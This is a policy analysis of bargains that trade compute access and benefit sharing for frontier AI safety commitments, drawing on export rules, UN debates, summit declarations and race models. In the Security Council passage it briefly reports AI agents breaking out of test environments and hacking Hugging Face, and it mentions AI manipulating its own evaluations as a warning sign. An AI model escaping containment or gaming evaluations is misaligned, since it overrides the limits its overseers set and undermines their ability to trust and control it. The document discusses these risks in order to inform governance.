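| US diffusion rule (2025, withdrawn) | Chips, up to a limit | Data-centre security, reporting, less reliance on hostile suppliers, aligned policies | US Commerce Department | Security of model weights, but no testing or limits on training |
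| Gulf agreements (2025) | Large supplies of chips | Protection against diversion, aligned security rules, reporting, investment in the US | US Commerce Department, through new licences | None announced, though the Microsoft–G42 deal promised responsible development |
| American AI Exports Program (2025) | Packages of US technology, with finance | Buying American, obeying export controls | US government, through licences and finance | Cybersecurity only |
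| US rule on chips for China (2026) | Case-by-case licences | Protected US supply, customer checks, a 25 percent payment | US Commerce Department | No |
| San Francisco Declaration (2026) | Cooperation and a general assurance of access | Protection of technology and infrastructure, more diverse suppliers | Each government, over its own technology | No |
| WAICO (2026) | Training, technology and a voice in setting standards | Membership and general support for safe AI | China for most of what it supplies, nobody for downloaded models | A general aim, but no specific duty |

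The conditions governments have set so far overwhelmingly concern security, political alignment and commerce. The diffusion rule's control on model weights comes closest to a safety condition, since a stolen frontier model could be dangerous. But the control would have secured models without making the models themselves safer, and the rule never took full effect. The Microsoft–G42 agreement may contain more on safety, but it was between companies.

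Preventing diversion does have some value for safety, because regulators can't enforce a limit on training if they don't know where the chips are. Customer checks, reporting and inspections would help an agency find large training runs, so a government that already requires them could add a safety condition fairly easily. However, officials who look for smuggled chips don't ordinarily examine what legitimate customers train on theirs.

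The safety conditions may be missing because most recipient states don't build frontier models. That explanation fits a country importing a few thousand chips, but it fits less well for the UAE, which may host some of the world's largest data centres, and not at all for China. The United States has obtained frontier safety commitments from companies in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but it has not made them a condition of foreign access to chips.

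Political alignment seems to help governments a lot in getting chips. A 2026 headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East linked looser chip curbs for the UAE to its support in a conflict with Iran. A government that can get chips by supporting an ally in a war has less need to earn them by inspecting AI laboratories. It may also doubt that keeping its safety promises would protect its supply if relations with Washington soured for other reasons.

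Recipient states have accepted intrusive conditions in return for chips. The UAE agreed to change its security rules and match its own data centres with investment in America, and G42 gave up Chinese equipment. But each demand makes the deal worth less to the recipient. In the earlier two-state example, the recipient gained 5 from compute and lost 2 on safety. Suppose the frontier state also demands investment that costs the recipient 4. The recipient would still accept the investment condition alone, for a gain of 1, but with the safety agreement added it would lose 1 and refuse. If the US government wanted safety commitments from the Gulf, it might therefore have to ask for less investment.

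## Which parties would a package bring in, and which would it put off?

A government has a reason to join a package that offers something it wants and can't get separately. Tying compute access to frontier safety commitments would therefore attract many recipient states, but it would do little to persuade the United States or China to restrain themselves.

AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Five delegations had raised it four years earlier. A government gives up nothing by making a speech, so these statements are better evidence of what governments want from AI than of what they would concede to get it.

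### Two debates at the United Nations

Delegates from nearly 170 states attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, found little common ground in their statements. The European Union and Australia wanted to base AI rules on human rights, which the main bloc of developing countries, the Group of 77 and China, didn't mention. The one recurring theme was universal access to AI technology and the ability to set conditions on that access.

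China's representative, Jia Guide, said countries had a right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, as Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reported. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said developing countries generally lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety and set standards, according to Wang and Chen's *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* ("International community calls for inclusive AI governance") (2026). Helping them build that capacity would be an unusual kind of benefit sharing, because it would improve safety directly.

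The dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, and governments will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes substantial agreement harder.

On September 23, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI a shared asset for humanity, according to The News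 International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* ("Security Council discusses AI development and responses to security risks") that Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries should not simply receive AI standards that they had not adequately helped to create, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

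### The United States and China

The US government wants its companies to stay ahead and to sell their technology abroad. It can withhold more than anyone else, since it controls exports of the best chips and hosts the leading AI companies. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the government has no incentive to limit its industry through an international agreement when it could regulate at home. President Trump has called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). At a summit of the US-led Pax Silica group in June, State Department official Jacob Helberg offered partnerships among free-market economies as the alternative to global rules (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

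Yet the United States has made one small safety agreement outside a package. Three days after the Security Council meeting, the US and China announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the same summit also dealt with rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics), coal exports and tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. In Wu's account, neither government's statement made the AI channel depend on a trade concession. But the channel doesn't require either country to slow down, so it is weak evidence that they would accept limits without a package.

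Adding compute for poorer countries would require the United States to give up more for a safety agreement without getting much that it wants in return. A package between the United States and China alone looks more promising, because each controls exports that the other needs. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, and the United States restricts chip exports.

Such a bargain still needs at least one government that wants the safety part. Suppose a mutual limit on training would give each country 4 points of benefit from reduced danger but take away 6 in lost advantage, for a net loss of 2. A trade settlement would be worth 3 points to each. The package would leave each country 1 point better off, so both would accept it if it were the only offer. But both would prefer the trade settlement alone, so neither would insist on adding the limit.

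China looks more open to a global package. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that Beijing is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Benefits for developing countries would also suit China's diplomacy, since it already promises them through its new AI cooperation organization. If safety and access were negotiated separately, China would probably keep supporting the access talks while accepting only light safety commitments. But Wilkinson and colleagues think it cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and a package that put data centres in Kenya or Bangladesh would not change that. China might therefore sign a package enthusiastically and still refuse the inspections needed to enforce a limit on its own companies.

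### Suppliers and wealthy importers

The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, chiefly Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, could undermine any agreement based on withholding hardware by continuing to sell it. They want to protect their technology and keep their customers. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have signed international statements on AI safety without being offered compute, and they would probably support a modest safety agreement negotiated separately from compute and benefit sharing. Like the chip-producing ally in the earlier three-state example, the producer countries could be put off by a package that restricted their sales further without compensating their companies.

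African countries that supply minerals have suggested linking those minerals to AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from two of them. The Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister connected AI infrastructure to cobalt and other critical minerals. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, tied an African role in setting AI rules to the continent's minerals, more of which he wants Africans to process themselves. A package could offer both countries a say in the rules and investment in processing. Their leverage is limited, though. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, for example, but chips use very little of it, so an export ban would hurt battery makers much more than AI companies.

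Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want large numbers of chips and can offer money, energy and sites for data centres. They already get chips through deals with Washington that include almost no requirements on frontier safety, so a UN package would offer them little. They would probably accept safety inspections if Washington made them a condition of a direct deal for chips they couldn't buy elsewhere, since they have already agreed to intrusive security rules. They would have little reason to agree to inspections in a separate agreement that didn't include chips.

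### Middle powers

Some middle powers already consider frontier AI dangerous and would sign a safety agreement that offered no compute or other benefits. On September 21, 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and work towards an international institution. Norway's government says that 22 leaders supported it at the launch, according to Jahangir and Hendrix.

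Others worry more about falling behind. Wilkinson and colleagues find that middle powers are less willing to adopt strict rules because they worry about access to frontier technology. The EU has shifted its attention from safety to competitiveness, and Britain's government promised AI regulation but then concentrated on attracting American investment. Guaranteed access to compute or models might reassure such governments that they could adopt stricter rules without losing their place in the AI economy. They could offer political support, technical expertise and large markets in return.

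India would be harder to satisfy. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly that every nation has a right to develop its own models, so India would probably refuse a package that offered access to American models only if it stopped training competing ones. It also has unusual bargaining power. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, call it the largest open market for technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market, and suggest that it could demand both frontier models and the means to build its own. Even if safety and benefit sharing were negotiated separately, India might still link them, since it has repeatedly linked separate issues in trade talks.

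### Poorer countries

Low- and middle-income countries have little control over frontier development, but an agreement would need their help to stop chip smuggling, and their support would make it look more legitimate. Many of them want technology. Bangladesh's prime minister, for example, asked the General Assembly for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that heavily indebted governments have little money for AI industries of their own but could still adopt the technology. For them, cheap access and training might be more useful than a data centre they would have to power and staff.

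Pakistan, Nigeria and Liberia disagree about AI safety. Pakistan said it takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A package could address that worry by guaranteeing access while frontier developers slowed down. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, was more dismissive, saying, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Liberia's representative, by contrast, told the Security Council that it could not wait for a collapse before organising collective defences.

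Some of these governments would sign safety statements without getting anything in return. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the statements from the first two AI summits, neither of which promised them chips. But those statements were not binding. A treaty that required governments to police chip exports or regulate data centres would cost them money, and many poorer countries would probably need help to join.

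Several governments have pressed harder for a say in the rules than for hardware. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said AI must be governed by rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Lamola and Kayikwamba Wagner made much the same demand. Offering these governments cloud credits in return for accepting a finished text would not give them that say, and might look like an attempt to buy off their objection.

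Frontier states could give these countries a voice without giving up any chips, but they would lose some control, because every full member of a body that decides by consensus has a veto. An advisory seat would be easier to grant, though governments that have complained about being left out might not value it much.

### The companies

AI companies own many of the models and data centres that governments would promise to share. They can also withhold information that inspectors would need about how their systems behave. A government that promised other countries cheap access to a frontier model would have to pay the developer or compel it to cooperate.

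Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes what AI executives proposed to the Security Council. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify commitments, common tests for dangerous behaviour and a system for reporting serious incidents. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Governments could negotiate all of these measures on a separate safety track.

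Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was more concerned about the concentration of powerful AI in a few companies and countries, and called for wider use of open-source tools. Recipient states would welcome that, but it would leave governments with less to withhold.

Whether AI developers supported a package would depend largely on who paid for it. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that low expected profits and uncertain regulation discourage companies from investing in poorer countries. If rich governments bought model access for those countries, the developers would gain customers and might lobby for the whole agreement, as Japanese exporters did for the Uruguay Round. If the agreement required developers to give access away, they would have a reason to lobby against all of it, including the safety rules they say they want.

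### What the AI summits suggest

The four major AI summits governments have held since 2023 provide a rough test of whether a broader agenda attracts more countries and whether it weakens the language on safety.

| Summit | Agenda | Who endorsed the main statements | Language on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Mainly frontier risks | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
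| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Ten countries and the EU for the leaders' declaration, 27 and the EU for the ministers' statement. The US signed, China did not | Promises work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Access, jobs, competition, the environment and governance | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the US or Britain | Lists safety among many aims |
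| New Delhi, February 2026 | Seven subjects, including skills, science, energy and access | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US and China | Recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" on security |

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on frontier developers and included only a short passage on helping developing countries. In Seoul, ministers went further and agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as help with building biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China attended those meetings but did not join the agreements (MLex, 2024).

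The New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), doesn't contain the word "safety". Its section on security mostly recommends voluntary measures and technical solutions. Companies' promises changed too. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In New Delhi, one of companies' two commitments was to gather evidence on how AI affects jobs and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

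Over these four summits, the agenda grew, the number of signatories roughly tripled and the safety language became much weaker. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, predicted that overcrowding would keep that summit from making real progress on governance, because safety had to compete with plans to spread AI.

The pattern can't prove that the broader agenda weakened the safety language. Each host chose its own agenda, and between the Seoul and Paris summits the United States elected a president opposed to most AI regulation. Governments that had already lost interest in safety may have added other subjects for that reason. A weaker statement is also easier to sign, regardless of which subjects it covers.

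Some details don't fit the pattern. Seoul's agenda was broader than Bletchley's, but the ministers there made more specific safety promises. The United States refused to sign in Paris and then signed an equally broad statement in New Delhi, so breadth alone doesn't explain its earlier refusal. Britain also refused in Paris, partly because it thought the statement didn't deal seriously enough with national security.

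More importantly, none of the summits offered compute in return for safety commitments. The benefits and security measures in the New Delhi declaration are all voluntary, and the declaration only "takes note" of a charter for spreading access to AI. The summits show what can happen when governments discuss many subjects together, but they don't test such an exchange.

### How many signatures does frontier safety need?

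Some advocates of a narrow agreement think the United States and China could achieve most of what is needed by themselves. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two governments don't need to agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, because neither wants to lose control of its own systems. They could agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or getting better at manipulating its evaluations. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, both countries would slow or pause certain kinds of development. Wagman admits that perfect verification is impossible, and wants to make cheating easy enough to detect, and the consequences serious enough, that neither side would try it.

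A wider agreement would add governments that could say no. Suppose each government decides independently, and the United States and China each have a 50 percent chance of accepting a limit. The chance that both accept is 25 percent. If the agreement also needs ten other governments, each with a 90 percent chance of accepting, the overall chance falls to about 9 percent. Offering compute might raise each of the ten to 98 percent, which would bring the overall chance up to about 20 percent. The offer would offset most of the drop caused by requiring those ten signatures, but it wouldn't make the United States or China more willing to sign.

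Two countries may be slightly too few, because they would need help from chip suppliers to stop others from catching up. Keeping the group small also doesn't remove the most difficult vetoes. Wilkinson and colleagues think American and Chinese interests are so far apart that rapid progress may have to wait for an AI crisis.

The main reply is that dangerous capabilities will spread. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling about threefold a year, a dangerous capability that costs $3 billion to train today would cost $1 billion in a year and about $110 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. Many more governments and companies could then afford it, and one that stayed outside the agreement could undo much of the agreement's benefit. It could also demand more for joining than it would accept today.

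This is a good argument for making other countries an offer before they can train such models. It is a weaker argument for delaying the first agreement until all of them have accepted, because the United States and China would keep advancing in the meantime. But if those two countries wrote the rules alone and presented them to everyone else later, they would be doing what Kayikwamba Wagner objected to.

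### Are the conditions coercive?

Some civil society groups' objection to conditional compute starts with who owns the compute. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), which the forum wrote with the Global South Alliance, says that AI has consolidated "neocolonial" patterns of development. By its account, a few American and Chinese companies control more than 90 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while people in poorer countries supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water. If the groups are right, those countries are owed compute in partial return for what they have already contributed, and asking for safety commitments in exchange would require them to contribute again.

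Wiaterek and Snoeij worry that benefit sharing could leave recipients dependent on their suppliers and become another form of competition between the United States and China, much like foreign aid. They don't reject benefit sharing, but they want recipients to use their markets and their roles in the supply chain to demand better terms.

Defenders of linkage can reply that both sides may gain. In the earlier two-state example, the package left the recipient 3 better off than it would have been with no agreement. The recipient was free to refuse, and it would have missed that gain if such offers had been banned.

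That reply depends on what the recipient could have had otherwise. Suppose it could buy the same chips freely, for a gain of 5, until the frontier state imposed export controls. The package would be 3 better than getting no chips, but 2 worse than buying them freely. The recipient might sign willingly and still have good reason to feel coerced, like the countries that signed the Uruguay package to avoid losing their existing trading rights. If the frontier state had a genuine safety reason for the controls and would have kept them anyway, the offer would look much more like an ordinary exchange.

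Whether recipients accept a package also depends on what its conditions require. A rule against using supplied chips to train a dangerous model would protect the recipient and its neighbours as well as the supplier. A demand to stop buying Chinese equipment mainly serves American interests, and recipients that want good relations with both China and the United States would find it much harder to accept.

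The forum and the alliance also want AI cooperation to follow the climate principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but those that contributed most to the problem do more. That would suit frontier safety quite well, since few countries train frontier models and the Bletchley declaration already gave the developers of these models a special responsibility. Recipient states would have lighter duties and less reason to feel coerced, but the United States and China would have to accept the heaviest duties.

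## Would shared compute weaken safety, and would the promises be believed?

How much sharing chips could weaken safety depends on who receives them. Even a large delivery would hardly affect the race to build the most capable models if the recipient is far from the frontier, but the effect could be serious if the recipient is China, or perhaps the UAE. The agreement also has to hold after one side has received what it wanted and could stop cooperating.

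### When does catching up make a race more dangerous?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states racing to deploy a powerful but risky technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. In each period it can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait for a chance to move up a level. A more capable version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. At the top level of knowledge, a state can deploy without any risk.

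If there is a disaster, each state loses 1. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state would mind its rival winning. Stafford and colleagues call this "enmity". For example, Britain would probably not take great risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might.

A simplified version of the follower's choice shows how this works. Suppose the follower is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys early, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise still loses. Waiting costs it *e*, and deploying early costs d + (1 − w − d)·e on average, so it gambles if

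e > d / (w + d).

In the table, the risk of disaster from deploying early is always 10 percent.

| | Cost of losing (*e*) | Chance of winning by gambling | Cost of waiting | Cost of gambling | Follower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile rivals | 0.6 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.52 | Gamble |
| Less hostile rivals | 0.3 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.31 | Wait |
| Less hostile, and the follower gets chips | 0.3 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.28 | Gamble |
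| The follower gets chips and a share of the prize | 0.2 | 30% | 0.20 | 0.22 | Wait |

In the third row, the chips improve the follower's chances just enough that a previously cautious follower stops waiting and acts recklessly. In the fourth, the leader also promises to share its gains, which makes losing tolerable, so the follower goes back to waiting.

In the full model, a race can also become safer when the follower catches up. The hostile follower in the first row gambles because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a technology it understands better, so it takes smaller risks. Stafford and colleagues find that narrowing the gap lowers the danger when the follower is both very hostile and fairly capable, but raises it when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower's technology is poor. Reducing enmity, by contrast,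 never makes a disaster more likely.

The benefit of catching up depends on the assumption that states learn to control a technology as they learn to build it. Stafford and colleagues suggest that computer hardware probably affects a race much as knowledge does, but a state doesn't learn how to control AI systems by receiving the chips to train them. Chips could therefore make the follower more powerful without making it more careful. The race model also assumes that losing is never as bad as a disaster. A government that thought the two equally bad (*e* = 1) would gamble however small its chance of winning.

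Sharing safety research can also raise the risk of disaster in this model. In one example with moderate hostility, the follower deploys its most capable system only if the chance of it causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. An improvement that took the risk from just above 17 percent to just below it would make a disaster more likely overall, because the follower would then deploy the system. Larger improvements, or improvements to systems that states would deploy anyway, reduce the danger.

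### Sharing the prize with a rival

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of catastrophe may not slow a race by itself. Suppose any country's first superhuman system has a 20 percent chance of causing a global disaster. A country that deploys first has an 80 percent chance of winning the prize. If it waits and its rival deploys, the risk of disaster is the same, and it has an 80 percent chance of getting whatever the winner leaves it. The disaster would do the same harm in both cases, so its size doesn't affect the choice, but a bigger share for the loser makes waiting more attractive.

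This argument applies only if the rival is going to deploy anyway. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. The United States and China are already competing hard, which favours Tan's version, but an agreement with inspections might give each reason to think the other would wait. Tan expects inspections to slow development but to leave a dangerous period near the end, when either side could rush to finish first. Sharing the benefits would make rushing less tempting.

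*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly finds that a mutual pause becomes stable in more cases as the winner's advantage shrinks. Its model also suggests that states race harder when they are certain superintelligence is possible, which is a reason to agree on how to share the gains before they become certain.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the most extreme form of sharing, between companies. In its model, three racing labs get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, and a common rule would stretch that to 69 months. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule, because none could get ahead. Washington and Beijing are very unlikely to share frontier research that completely, and sharing only some of it might narrow the gap between them without removing the prize for getting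 ahead.

These models give some support to tying safety to benefit sharing. But they support giving a share of the winnings to a rival that might otherwise race, whereas most of the proposed packages would give compute to countries that aren't in the race. Giving compute to the rival would partly defeat the purpose.

### Less time to catch a cheat

Extra compute would also make a pause harder to police. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the follower is six months behind the leader and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. Catching up takes longer than six months because about four-fifths of the follower's progress at first comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. So if both countries agree to pause and the follower secretly continues, the leader has up to 12 months to find out and respond.

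A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring a window shorter than about 6.9 months would cost the two countries more than they gain from the pause, so giving the follower equal compute would make the agreement unworkable from the first day. Halving the cost of monitoring would make it workable, at least at first.

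Even without sharing, the window shrinks as both countries install more chips. It falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two, so the pause lasts about 19 months. Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario with an assumed cost of monitoring, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the number of months.

### What is safest to share?

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post by the researcher Michel Justen, distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Benefit sharing leaves the balance of power between provider and recipient roughly as it was, while power sharing changes it. Monitored access to a model is usually a benefit, while model weights, offensive weapons and a veto over what the leader deploys are forms of power. The distinction isn't sharp, since a large enough irrevocable payment also changes the balance.

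The table ranks the main options roughly from safest to most dangerous.

| What the recipient gets | Could it help build dangerous AI? | Can the provider take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Only if the recipient can buy chips or expertise with it | Future payments only |
| Finished applications | Hardly | Yes, if the provider hosts them |
| Monitored model access | Somewhat, through misuse or help with AI research | Yes, at once |
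| Compute limited to running models | More, since the recipient may choose the model | Yes if rented. If delivered, only with working limits on the chips |
| Training compute | Yes | Yes if rented, mostly no if delivered |
| Weights of a frontier model | Yes, immediately | No |

The risk depends as much on the details of what is shared as on the type of sharing. Justen suggests that the United States could offer models one to three generations old, models built for a single purpose such as healthcare, or access to models that run slowly and in few copies. But monitored access becomes riskier if customers can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples. Gomes cites an experiment that undid a commercial model's safety training through the developer's own service, using ten harmful examples at a cost of less than $0.20.

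Compute for running models is also hard to separate from compute for training them. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, which mostly involves running it. A provider that rents out chips can watch for such training, but a provider that has shipped them needs the chips themselves to enforce any limit on training.

### Limits built into the chips

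In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe how AI chips might provide them. Each chip would carry a small security processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove what the chip had been doing, or block work that broke agreed rules, such as a training run above a certain size. If someone tampered with the case, the chip would disable itself.

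A supplier and a recipient would both have to trust the design. The recipient might fear that its data centres contained a hidden switch the supplier could use to turn them off, and the supplier might fear that the recipient could remove the limits. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification. Every operation would pass through both, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed.

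Inspectors would also have to watch the factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and account for older chips without the processor. They could check production by taking apart one in every thousand finished chips. If a government slipped in 1,000 altered chips, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. With 5,000, the chance would exceed 99 percent. The system would therefore be fairly good at stopping large secret training runs, which need many chips, but worse at protecting a model's weights, because a thief might need to defeat only one chip.

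*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that this technology was not ready in April 2026. Companies already sell chips with security modules, but they designed the modules to withstand commercial threats, not a government determined to break them. Aarne and Petrie think that a basic version could spread relatively quickly but that very high confidence would take longer. Until then, renting out compute is the more dependable way to keep control of it.

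### Who could break the bargain?

Renting access suits the provider better than the recipient, because the recipient comes to depend on it. Suppose a recipient values hosted models at 5 units a year and puts the burden of its safety promises at 2. At first, it would leave if the provider made extra demands with a burden above 3. A few years later, its hospitals and tax offices run on those models, and losing them would cause disruption equal to another 6, so it would accept extra demands of up to 9. A government that foresees this may refuse the offer or insist on chips it can keep. The US briefly required a licence for foreign access to Anthropic's models, which gave recipients a reason to worry.

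If the recipient does get chips, then the supplier is the one who has to worry that the other side will break its promise. The usual answer is to deliver the chips in stages, so that a recipient that does so loses whatever hasn't arrived. Suppose a supplier sends chips in four yearly deliveries. Each delivery is worth 5 to the recipient and adds 3 to what the recipient could gain by breaking a limit on training.

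| Deliveries received | Gain from cheating | Value of deliveries still to come | Deposit needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15 | None |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | None |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | More than 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | More than 12 |

Staging works well for the first two years and then fails, because by then the recipient has more compute to cheat with and less still to receive. The supplier could keep promising newer chips, or the recipient could put money in escrow with a neutral third party, who would pay it out if the recipient cheated. Justen mentions escrow only as a speculative idea. Someone would have to rule on whether a breach had occurred, and no deposit would be large enough to deter a recipient from cheating to build a system that could dominate the world economy.

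Small steps that each side can reverse could protect the recipient too. Justen gives the example of China halting part of its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. But China could also restart that part in secret.

That is why most of these schemes need outside verification, for example by an international agency with inspectors from several countries. Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of discovering a secret advance in time is enough, because a government that gets caught loses so much. But if a government cheated anyway, perhaps because it had misjudged the odds, it would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding. Governments that found that risk unacceptable would have to pay for much more monitoring.

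### Why a promise of money may fall apart

Money is among the safest things to share, but a leader's promise to keep paying may be hard to believe. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader that pays a follower not to race. As the leader pulls further ahead, it worries less about the follower rejoining the race, and at some point it can stop paying. The follower foresees this and plans to resume racing just before the payments would stop. The leader foresees that too, so the deal never begins.

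Sharing technology can avoid the problem. In the model, the leader passes on an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap stays the same, so the follower could always rejoin the race if the leader stopped sharing. In one example, the bargain works only when the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three discoveries ahead would rather stop sharing. Cash isn't always worse than sharing technology, and it can work where discoveries come slowly.

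The benefits that hold the leader to its promises do so by preserving the follower's ability to pose a threat, as civilian nuclear aid may have done. Hosted models are safer, but they would probably have the same weakness as cash, because the follower would learn little about building its own. The result also gives followers a reason to become more dangerous, since a country too far behind to threaten anyone may get no offer. Justen fears that governments might speed up their AI programmes to gain bargaining power.

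Most recipient states cannot make a threat of this kind. Whether the United States kept supplying Kenya or Bangladesh would depend on what else it wanted from them, such as help against chip smuggling, and on its reputation with other governments. Those countries would be wise to ask for some benefits that would outlast a cut-off, such as trained engineers and power stations.

### A leader that needs no partners

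Even the technology-sharing bargain covers only the period before the race ends. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps the final, decisive discovery for itself, and the follower accepts this because it has gained so much from earlier sharing. The follower is most willing to accept these terms when any single discovery is unlikely to be the decisive one. As AI systems get closer to a decisive discovery, the follower expects less from future sharing and has more reason to race.

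Justen calls making these promises credible a formidable problem and doesn't claim to have solved it. A state with extremely advanced AI might have new weapons, enormous wealth and perhaps a defence against nuclear attack. It would then have little reason to fear sanctions, honour treaties or protect its reputation. Just believing that this could happen would be enough to make other governments doubt any promise the leading state made today.

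They might even go to war rather than just refuse to sign. States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes started preventive wars, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Some experts doubt that the advantage would be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence, and others expect espionage to close the gap.

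If the advantage could be decisive, a promise to share later is worth little, and the leader would have to give up some power beforehand. It might share defensive technology, or let the follower veto deployment of the leader's most capable systems. A veto is safer than handing over model weights, but it protects the follower only while the leader can't ignore it. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help states make binding commitments, but nobody has shown how, so an agreement signed now couldn't rely on it.

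### How long does the leverage last?

Access to a particular model quickly loses its value. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. The best downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by only months. A government that accepted ten years of inspections in return for today's best model could soon get an equally good one for almost nothing.

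But the newest systems may stay scarce, and some purposes require them. Cheap access to last year's models would be little help to a country whose banks face attackers using this year's. In Stafford and Trager's model, much of the benefit of a discovery comes from having it when others don't, so a provider that keeps advancing always has something to withhold. Governments and companies may also keep the most capable general models off the open market because criminals could misuse them.

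Prices have also fallen mainly for running models that someone else has trained. Gomes argues that the compute for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated. In a 2024 survey he cites, only 30 countries hosted public cloud regions with AI chips, and the United States and China had 49 of the 101 regions. A country that relies on cheap access through a foreign company instead of its own chips may also come to depend on that company's permission.

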